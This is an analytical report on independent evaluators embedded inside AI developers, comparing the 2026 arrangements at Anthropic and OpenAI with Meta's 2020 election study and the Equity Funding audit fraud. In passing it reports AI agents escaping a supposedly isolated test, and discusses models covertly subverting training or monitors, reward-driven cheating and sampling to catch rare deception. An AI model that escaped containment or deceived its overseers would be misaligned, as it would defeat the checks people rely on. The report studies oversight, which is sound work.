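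Defenders of the inquiry replied that OpenAI had twice widened the investigators' access when the first arrangement proved inadequate. This answers the complaint about time well, since the extra visits produced most of the important findings. But the wider access depended on OpenAI's willingness. The company turned down the wider data request on 3 August and agreed to most of a similar one on 14 August, and the investigators could not have forced it to agree either time. The seven questions and the dates stayed the same throughout, so the extra access improved the account of the same week in July.

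## Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The METR and Redwood inquiry was the second embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer. In these assessments, outsiders work inside the company, ideally with access similar to its staff's. In the first assessment, in March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses that someone without inside access would probably have missed. Charnock and colleagues regard this pilot as proof that such work is feasible and valuable, but note that it covered only a narrow range of Anthropic's activity.

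### The September pledges

Two chief executives promised much more in September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public. Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support for the idea. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies made a weaker pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, which a company could fulfil with a week of API tests.

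"Employee-like" access has no fixed meaning, because a company's employees may have very different permissions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and talk directly to employees. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Charnock and colleagues are more specific, and would give evaluators the same access as staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers in alignment, the study of whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

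### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The fullest account of the terms is a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

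METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

These terms are better for readers than those of the August inquiry, which let OpenAI remove any non-public information. Readers who know the permitted categories can at least ask whether a redaction plausibly belongs in one. However, if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, the category for architectures might prevent METR from explaining the cause, even if it could report the danger.

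Anthropic had therefore started to carry out its pledge within about a month. Almost everything the public knows about the access comes from the company, though, and METR's reports will be better evidence of whether staff talk freely. In November, METR published a report on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report caused concern about how close the top companies were to automating that work. NPR does not connect the report to the embedded team.

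Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. The Accenture partnership meets Anthropic's own criteria less well. These say that an evaluator should hold no equity in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Given its size, Accenture as a whole is unlikely to depend on Anthropic, but a new evaluation unit might if much of its income came from Anthropic or from clients who use Anthropic's models.

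### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company specialising in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms. OpenAI gives each assessor some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what OpenAI thinks the assessment needs.

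| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access | Who sets priorities | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months, six people | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Four claims fixed at the start | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A first phase covering that run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | METR, within the agreed run and access | The public, after redaction |
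| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Transluce, but OpenAI decides on requests for more access | The public, with a full version for a board committee |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Findings to appear as the work progresses | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's platform | Work centres on monitoring and debugging OpenAI's training | OpenAI's researchers |

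METR has the most freedom to choose its own questions. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. Such misbehaviour can arise in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so a badly designed reward can teach the model to cheat. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

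Random sampling lets METR see episodes that no monitor flagged, but it is likely to miss very rare behaviour. If one transcript in 100,000 contained an attempt to deceive the developer, a random sample of 30,000 would have about a 74% chance of including none of them. METR will therefore probably have to combine random samples with targeted searches, which find only the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to look for.

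Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an outside review. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire wants to stay independent, but help with debugging does not show the public whether OpenAI's models are safe.

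*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the assessor Transluce, gives the clearest description of the conditions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and supplies the devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests. It can also ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If they disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

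Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions of non-public information. But it is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it has access to at least one. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal-only model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it could tell the board committee, which receives the unredacted findings, but it could not tell the public.

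### What Apollo may publish

Apollo Research is studying subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the training or controls that keep it, or its successors, in line with the developer's intentions. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and describes this right as essential to the agreement.

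OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo might therefore report that a reward encouraged a model to hide its actions but be unable to show the reward, the training examples or the transcripts. Readers would then have to trust Apollo's judgement, although Apollo could explain how much the redactions weakened the case.

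The ban on suppressing bad news also depends on OpenAI's motive, which is hard to prove. Almost any evidence about an unreleased model is confidential, so OpenAI would usually have a second, legitimate reason to remove an embarrassing passage. Anthropic's list of categories is better in this respect because METR only needs to ask what kind of information a passage contains. OpenAI's rule would work better if an independent person could read the disputed passage and decide.

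Apollo must treat what employees tell it differently from documents. It cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it as its own finding. If OpenAI attests to the gap, readers have only the company's word, which is weaker evidence than Apollo's own finding, although a false attestation would harm OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses and Apollo finds no record, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

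Such a refusal is hard to interpret. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to 100 statements from staff, of which 80 are true, and OpenAI refuses to confirm 40 of the true ones because they are embarrassing or secret. If OpenAI is honest, it must also refuse to confirm all 20 false ones. A refused statement then has a 67% chance of being true (40 of 60), compared with 80% before OpenAI answered. A reader who took every refusal as an admission that the statement was true would be wrong a third of the time.

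The result changes if OpenAI has to give reasons. Suppose it shows that 18 of the 20 false statements are mistaken and leaves the other refusals unexplained. Then 40 of the 42 unexplained refusals, or about 95%, would concern true statements. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the agreement might be improved with little effort. OpenAI could be required to explain each refusal, at least to Apollo, and Apollo could be allowed to publish how many refusals had no convincing explanation.

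The count also matters because a company could produce a misleading report in which every sentence was true, by confirming reassuring remarks and declining to confirm awkward ones. Apollo's right to disclose refusals limits this risk if it reports every refusal, not just those it considers important.

There is a fair argument for requiring confirmation. Engineers can be wrong, and OpenAI's staff kept revising their own understanding of events during the August inquiry. The rule keeps office rumour out of a public report, but it works well only if Apollo can look up the records itself. If its access is narrow, its reports will depend more on attestations.

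### The October dismissals

Staff also have to be willing to talk. In October 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) relays OpenAI's account from news reports. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the dismissals concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" and that the decision had nothing to do with the three raising safety concerns.

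The researchers had published their own account a day before that statement. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and an advisory council, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied that they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. He had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood, according to the letter, while the company was still writing new ones for an unprecedented situation.
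- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He had coordinated with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end that access when she no longer needed it. The department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

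All three also denied being the source of a leak to The Information about new architectures that would be harder to monitor.

The two accounts agree on more than the public argument suggests. The letter acknowledges that Korbak and Balesni communicated closely with outsiders and that Wang opened the message. The dispute is about whether this broke the rules, and nobody can settle it without seeing the findings of OpenAI's investigation. If staff were working under unfinished policies, as the letter says, an employee could have broken a rule without realizing it.

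Employees may become less candid whichever side is right. An engineer deciding whether to tell an assessor about a failed safeguard now knows that METR's main technical contact lost his job amid allegations about sharing information. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the previous week. They have an interest in making that claim, and no survey of staff supports it, but the fear would be reasonable. An assessor would also struggle to detect the loss of candor, because an employee who stays silent leaves no record.

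The letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. The November agreements do this in part, by limiting whom the assessors can talk to. According to NPR, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule is worst for unlisted employees who want to report a problem without managers learning who they are. Apollo may also have to ask OpenAI to confirm what an employee said, and the request could reveal the source.

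### Short of the pledge

Transluce said that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. Apollo had also found that the pilot's terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Since two of the four assessors describe their own access this way, it is hard to argue that the agreements fulfil Altman's promise.

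Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Slack access would let an assessor find disagreements and half-noticed problems that never reach a formal document. It would also expose personal remarks and unrelated trade secrets, so a search limited to certain channels might be a reasonable compromise. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

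OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge in its announcement.

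The disagreement sharpened in early December. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of treating the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" OpenAI intended to give, and said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while talks continued. Nightingale judged the access too limited to assess the claims in Apollo's remit.

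Nightingale's judgement seems right if Meinke's description is accurate. Access to one part of one model's training could at best help assessors check the first claim, about what training rewarded. Checking the claim about internal use requires records of what agents did in the company's daily work, and checking the claim about detection requires tests of the monitors. OpenAI also referred to public and unreleased models, in the plural, in its announcement. Chen referred to "initial" access, so more may follow, and the two sides may partly be arguing about timing.

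Apollo's right to describe its limits has already been useful, because the public heard of the dispute within three weeks of the announcement. But Chen's reaction shows that using it can strain relations with the company, which may discourage a group that wants to be invited back. Faisal adds that OpenAI has opposed government-led evaluation, arguing that the US government lacks the necessary expertise and that companies can host outside groups instead. That argument is weaker if the outside groups cannot see enough to reach a conclusion.

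### Better terms and their costs

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover, at minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls restrict them, and whether the models are aligned. None of the four November agreements seems to focus on permissions, although the Hugging Face attack began with agents that escaped a supposedly isolated test.

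The paper favors continuous assessment over a fixed period. Six weeks may be enough to review a set of tests, but a company can use up much of that time on approvals and missing data, and the assessors leave before they can see whether it fixes the problems they found. A flexible period would let them follow up on unexpected results. Continuous assessment costs both sides more, exposes more trade secrets, and gives assessors time to grow close to the people they are assessing, which is a well-known problem among resident examiners at banks.

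A developer that chooses when an assessment happens can schedule it to avoid a difficult period. Regular reviews prevent this but give staff time to prepare. Reviews triggered by an incident begin when the need is greatest, though some harm may already have occurred. Unannounced visits show ordinary practice best, but they disrupt work and are of little use if assessors must wait days for equipment and system access. Charnock and colleagues propose continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Until that is feasible, they would accept periodic reviews of flexible length.

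The paper proposes that assessors receive any further information they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Equal access makes it harder for a company to hide a problem by leaving it out of the agreed scope. Assessors will also come across secrets they did not need, so the paper suggests vetting, supervision, limits on what they can take off the premises, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules matter in a field this small. Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI.

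The assessors would keep editorial control, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and indicate whether any redaction was material. The developer would have to accept the reputational and legal risk of findings it could not suppress, and would need lawyers and engineers to check each report. A team with a deadline every three months might also avoid questions that take six months to answer, although the paper doesn't forbid longer projects, so a team could report unfinished work and label it as such.

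Serious concerns would go first to a named senior employee, who would be formally accountable for the response, and then to a board or similar body. At OpenAI this would be the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The company would also publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. An internal body can read the unredacted evidence, but it belongs to the company under review. Charnock and colleagues propose that unresolved concerns eventually go to a government body. That would put more pressure on the company if the government body had legal powers, though employees might say less to an assessor who could report them to the state.

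### Access and evidence

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's controls and procedures, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Apollo therefore wants access equivalent to an employee's. To study training, it would examine intermediate checkpoints, transcripts, training environments, reward signals, example data and how the developer responded to warning signs. A reviewer who saw only one stage might find a harmless reward and miss an earlier one that taught the model to deceive.

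The AI Evaluator Forum, which has endorsed embedded assessments, has published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. Such a record helps readers judge how freely the assessor worked, but it does not ensure that the assessor could see enough to answer the question, which is what Apollo's demands concern.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful once companies have granted access. Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, shows why this is difficult. OpenAI promised to show Apollo the behaviour its own monitors had flagged. Apollo could read every flagged transcript, find only false alarms, and still have no evidence about attempts the monitors missed. To get that evidence, it would need a random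 sample of unflagged transcripts, a way to check that the sample was drawn from all internal use, and a test of whether its own search would recognise an attempt. With all three, Apollo could estimate how many attempts it might have missed, which it could not do with unlimited office access alone.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that each finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined. A favourable METR report on one training run would therefore not cover OpenAI's next model. They also object to embedding, at least as companies now practise it, because leading developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. They warn that evaluators who come to regard this as normal may serve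 the developers' purposes and neglect the schools, employers and hospitals that use the models. This is a good reason not to rely on embedded assessors alone, but outsiders without access could not examine training or internal agents at all.

Some American legislators want to require by law what now depends on the companies' goodwill. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, and a federal bill that would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. A California law passed in September creates an official designation for evaluators but does not require developers to use designated evaluators. The Illinois law would prevent a developer from refusing an audit altogether, but the developer would still hire the auditor.

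## Academic researchers on Meta's servers: the 2020 election study

Outsiders began working inside AI developers only in 2026, and most of their findings are still to come. In 2020, social scientists tried a similar arrangement with Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. They needed the company because only it could change what users saw and record how they responded. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project from June 2020 and published his assessment in 2023, so there is an outsider's account as well as the participants'.

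### How Meta and the academics divided the work

Researchers at Meta first approached Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who led a team with 15 other academics. The academics chose the questions and study designs. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a design only if it broke the law, threatened users' privacy or was infeasible.

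Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. Tucker called this "crucial to our independence" in a news report by Kurt Wagner (2020). The decision also limited their access to data. Michael Wagner explained to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them use the raw data. This team refused such posts and so never held the records of individual users. Meta's researchers handled those records, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen as a Meta colleague ran an analysis.

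The papers show how Meta and the academics shared control. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, describe an experiment on 23,377 consenting users that ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For half of them, Facebook ranked posts from politically like-minded sources lower, which cut the share of such posts in what they saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party. They had registered their analysis plan before the data became available, so neither side could pick the most flattering measures after seeing the results. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block any result.

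The experiment still ran on Meta's systems. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics, and its servers applied the change in ranking. The paper reported that a fault in those servers briefly let more like-minded posts through on 2 and 3 November, the eve and day of the election. In November 2023, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues removed a row from a supplementary table because it had wrongly described what one of Facebook's enforcement records measured (*Author Correction*, 2023). Neither problem threatens the main result. Other researchers can repeat the calculations by applying for the de-identified data through an archive at the University of Michigan, but they cannot check how Meta produced the data from its own records.

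### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner watched about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read drafts, emails and the project's governing documents. In *Science*, he called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking", but concluded that the project should not be a model for later collaborations because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta.

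He found the research methods sound. The two groups often disagreed about methods, and Meta's researchers offered suggestions freely, but the academics made the decisions. They also kept Meta's publicity staff out of their discussions. When Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the papers appeared, Stroud and Tucker objected and the company waited. But they could not control the statement's content. Clegg wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. Stroud replied that this was "not the statement we would make", according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*.

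The academics depended on Meta much more when they needed to find out which data existed. "Researchers don't know what they don't know," Wagner wrote, and a company has no clear incentive to tell them everything. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more. One team wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individual users. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, because another team on the project was working with a different kind of it. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

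An AI developer could likewise truthfully tell a regulator that it doesn't have a particular dataset, even if it has other records that would answer the regulator's question. To find those records, the regulator would need a catalogue of the company's data or the right to ask which records could answer the question.

Meta also limited the questions the academics could ask. They could study what happened when people left Facebook for a while or saw posts in chronological order, but Meta did not let them invent new features and test whether these reduced polarization. If Meta said a design was infeasible, outsiders would find it hard to dispute this because the company knows far more about its own engineering.

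Meta and the academics jointly decided the order of the papers, with Meta guiding the decision. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes a report that says he described them as having "pushed" for this order. The first headlines were mostly good for Meta. But the academics had their own reasons to agree, because experiments were also quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal. Wagner didn't consider the order proof of manipulation, but his evidence shows that a company can influence what the public learns first without changing the papers themselves.

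These academics could refuse Meta's money partly because they had other sources of funding to pay for research assistants and a publicity firm. Wagner pointed out that many experts elsewhere could not afford this, so a ban on payment might leave the work to researchers at rich universities. The project also lasted only as long as Meta wanted it to. Senator Edward Markey complained in a letter that the company was not running a similar study in the next election cycle.

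*Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* compares this situation with research on drugs, tobacco and food, where companies have also tried to influence academics. Scientists in those fields can often produce their own data, but a social media company has exclusive control of the relevant records. It can therefore influence research by deciding who works with the data, even if it pays no researchers.

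### Emergency changes during the experiment

The main dispute about the project's results concerns an experiment reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave some users a chronological feed, while a comparison group kept Facebook's usual feed, ranked by an algorithm. The chronological feed contained 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggested that the algorithm was protecting users from misinformation.

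A year later, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the ranked feed had changed. Around the election, Meta had made 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using another dataset supplied by Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. The experiment overlapped with 51 days of that period.

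A rough calculation suggests that without the emergency measures, the ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference could have been considerably smaller than the 41% the paper reported. If the chronological feed's share of such content is set at 100, the ranked feed's was about 59. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% on 51 of the experiment's 91 days and had no effect on the chronological feed, the ranked feed would have averaged about 68 without them, or 32% lower than the chronological feed. If they cut it by 24% on all 91 days, the ranked feed would have averaged about 78, or 22% lower.

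The true effect could lie outside that range. Guess and colleagues counted posts from users whom Facebook had flagged at least twice, whereas the critics counted links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy. A surge of election falsehoods may also have hidden part of the measures' effect. The dates of the measures are uncertain too. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked memo that Jackson helped to write, from the congressional inquiry into the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The memo covers 12 of the 63 measures. Meta withdrew some of them on 30 November or in early December and restored them after the attack, so the 24% fall cannot be a clean measure of their effect. The congressional committee had the full list with dates but did not publish it.

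The original authors stood by their conclusions, replying that their results applied to the algorithm Facebook used during the study and that their paper had warned that another ranking system might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Michael Wagner told the editor of *Science* that the changes were public knowledge but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. The editor, Holden Thorp, decided the paper needed no correction but published an editorial to alert readers, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reposts a Wall Street Journal report.

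Both sides have a good case. The finding can be correct for the autumn of 2020, as the authors maintain, but a reader could easily take "Facebook's algorithm" to mean the ordinary one. Readers could not learn from a general warning about other ranking systems that this one had changed partway through. The problem is probably smaller for the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, since both groups had ranked feeds and the emergency measures would usually have affected both.

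Bagchi and colleagues raised a further concern, that a company could change its algorithm to look better if it knew researchers were studying it. They did not show that Meta had done this, and a tense election gave Meta another obvious reason to change its algorithm. But the registered plan bound only the researchers, so Meta did not have to register such changes, even though the ranked feed was one of the two feeds being compared.

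### The users missing from Facebook's data

An earlier error affected data that Facebook had supplied through Social Science One, a research consortium. The dataset listed web links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times and counted how many people had viewed, clicked or reacted to each one. Researchers had used it for about two years when Facebook announced, on 10 September 2021, that the US figures left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, roughly half of its US users. At least 110 researchers had received the flawed data, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, another repost of a press report.

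Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published, Feinberg reported in the *Independent*. Those figures came from the company's "Widely Viewed Content Report", according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Giglietto could check the dataset without access to Facebook's servers only because the company had published overlapping figures for another purpose.

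One affected team published a detailed recalculation. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) had been studying a different and openly disclosed gap, the exclusion of links with fewer than 100 public shares. Readers tend to share fake news publicly more often than other links they see, so this threshold made fake news look more common than it was. The team measured the effect by comparing Facebook's data with records from Nielsen, an audience research company:

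| Data for December 2018 | Share of clicks that went to fake news |
|---|---|
| Nielsen, all clicks from Facebook | 2.5% |
| Facebook's dataset, original version | 10% |
| Facebook's dataset, corrected version | 7% |
| Nielsen, only links in Facebook's dataset | 7% |
| Nielsen, only links with over 100 public shares | 7% |

The corrected data reduced the overstatement from four times the Nielsen figure to about three times, and the paper's main result still held. The error had made Facebook look worse, which is some evidence against a deliberate attempt to flatter the company. It had also produced a visible mismatch between the original 10% and the 7% that the team obtained from Nielsen's records. But the gap could have had innocent explanations, such as differences between mobile and desktop use, so the team could not have inferred from it alone that half the users were missing.

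Other studies may have fared worse. Platformer wrote that the bad data had effectively ruined the research in progress, but one recalculated paper cannot show how many results failed. Studies of politics were probably at particular risk, since the data left out the people who showed the least sign of a political leaning. The researcher Cody Buntain, in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, said that academics should have demanded that Facebook do more to show the data were valid.

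### Missing records and an untypical period

A completeness test like the one METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI could in principle have exposed the missing users. It would not have revealed the emergency changes during the feed experiment, because every record from those three months could have been present and accurate. To notice those changes, the academics needed a dated list of changes to the ranking system, and someone had to compare it with the dates of the experiment.

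The two faults also differ in how easily researchers can repair them. Facebook could supply data on the missing half of its users, and Allen and colleagues could rerun their calculations. The other fault is harder to repair, because more data from the autumn of 2020 would not show how the ordinary algorithm would have performed during the same election. Researchers could narrow their claim, or estimate the effect of the changes to the algorithm if Meta disclosed enough about them. Otherwise they would need a new experiment in a calmer period, which Meta would have to permit.

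Even a new experiment can soon go out of date. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) discusses a more recent paper from the project, for which all the measurements again came from Meta's systems. The researchers concede that the measure they tested is no longer possible in the United States, where Meta ended third-party fact-checking in April 2025.

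The same distinction applies to tests of AI models. If a developer tightened a safety filter halfway through a month of testing, a reviewer could have every transcript and still describe a service that no customer would ever use. The developer might have a good reason for the change, as Meta did. The reviewer would need a log of changes to the model, its filters and its tools, and preferably notice before each change, so that they could repeat a few tests on both versions.

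Some researchers now look for ways to avoid relying on the company. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), by Jenny Allen and Tucker, who had co-led the academics at Meta, discusses experiments on social media feeds that do not need the platform's cooperation. Outsiders can similarly use ordinary customer accounts to test an AI model that is already on sale, but they have no such access to a model the developer has not released.

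## Financial auditors who rely on the client's records and computers

Financial auditors have long worked on their clients' premises. They start from ledgers that the client keeps on computers it runs, and the client usually pays them. The academics at Meta dealt with missing records and an atypical period. Some auditors have faced a worse problem, because the client had forged the records.

### Invented loans and policies at Equity Funding

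Equity Funding Corporation of America, based in Los Angeles, sold mutual fund shares and life insurance as a package. A customer might buy $1,000 of fund shares, borrow $400 against them from the company, and use the loan to pay the year's insurance premium. The company earned commissions on the sales and held the loans as assets.

Staff at Equity Funding began inventing loans as early as 1964, according to the *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional association. They made manual accounting entries that raised both total customer loans and commission income, but created almost no matching records for individual borrowers. Grosman, the accountant in charge of auditing the company after its collapse, recalled in *How to audit a known fraud* (1976) that one entry a month or a quarter was enough. By the end of 1972, $61 million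 of the loans, or 61%, were fictitious.

Around 1969 the company also began inventing insurance policies and selling them to other insurers. Insurers often sell policies to each other, a practice called reinsurance. For each policy, Equity Funding received cash worth about 80% of the first year's premium and owed the reinsurer 90% of the premiums for later years. A fake policy had no customer to pay those premiums, so Equity Funding paid them itself, with money it raised by inventing more policies.

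Fake policies with premiums of $1 million brought in $800,000. A year later the company owed $900,000 on them, and to raise that it needed new fake policies with premiums of $1.125 million. If no policy lapsed and no other cash came in, total premiums on the fake policies had to grow by a factor of 2.125 every year, reaching about $20 million in the fifth year. At the end of 1972 the company's records showed $3.2 billion of life insurance, of which about $2.1 billion did not exist.

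The computer mainly helped to hide the fraud, though the press called it a computer fraud. Staff used it to spread the invented policies over the months of 1972, since a sudden jump might have attracted attention. According to Robertson's 1973 *Fortune* article, *Those daring young con men of equity funding*, the records assigned the fake business to "Department 99". Managers attributed the department's growth to mass-marketing sales. A few young women in a small office a couple of miles from headquarters wrote applications and health records for the policies, apparently without understanding the purpose. They were far from finished when the fraud came out.

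### What the auditors received

For the 1972 audit, the company gave its auditors a printed list of customer loans. It had about 20,000 real customers but wanted to show 50,000, so staff repeated real loans to reach that total. They left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Repeated numbers gave the auditors no reason for suspicion, because there are only 1,000 possible three-digit endings and each would appear about 50 times on a genuine list of 50,000 loans.

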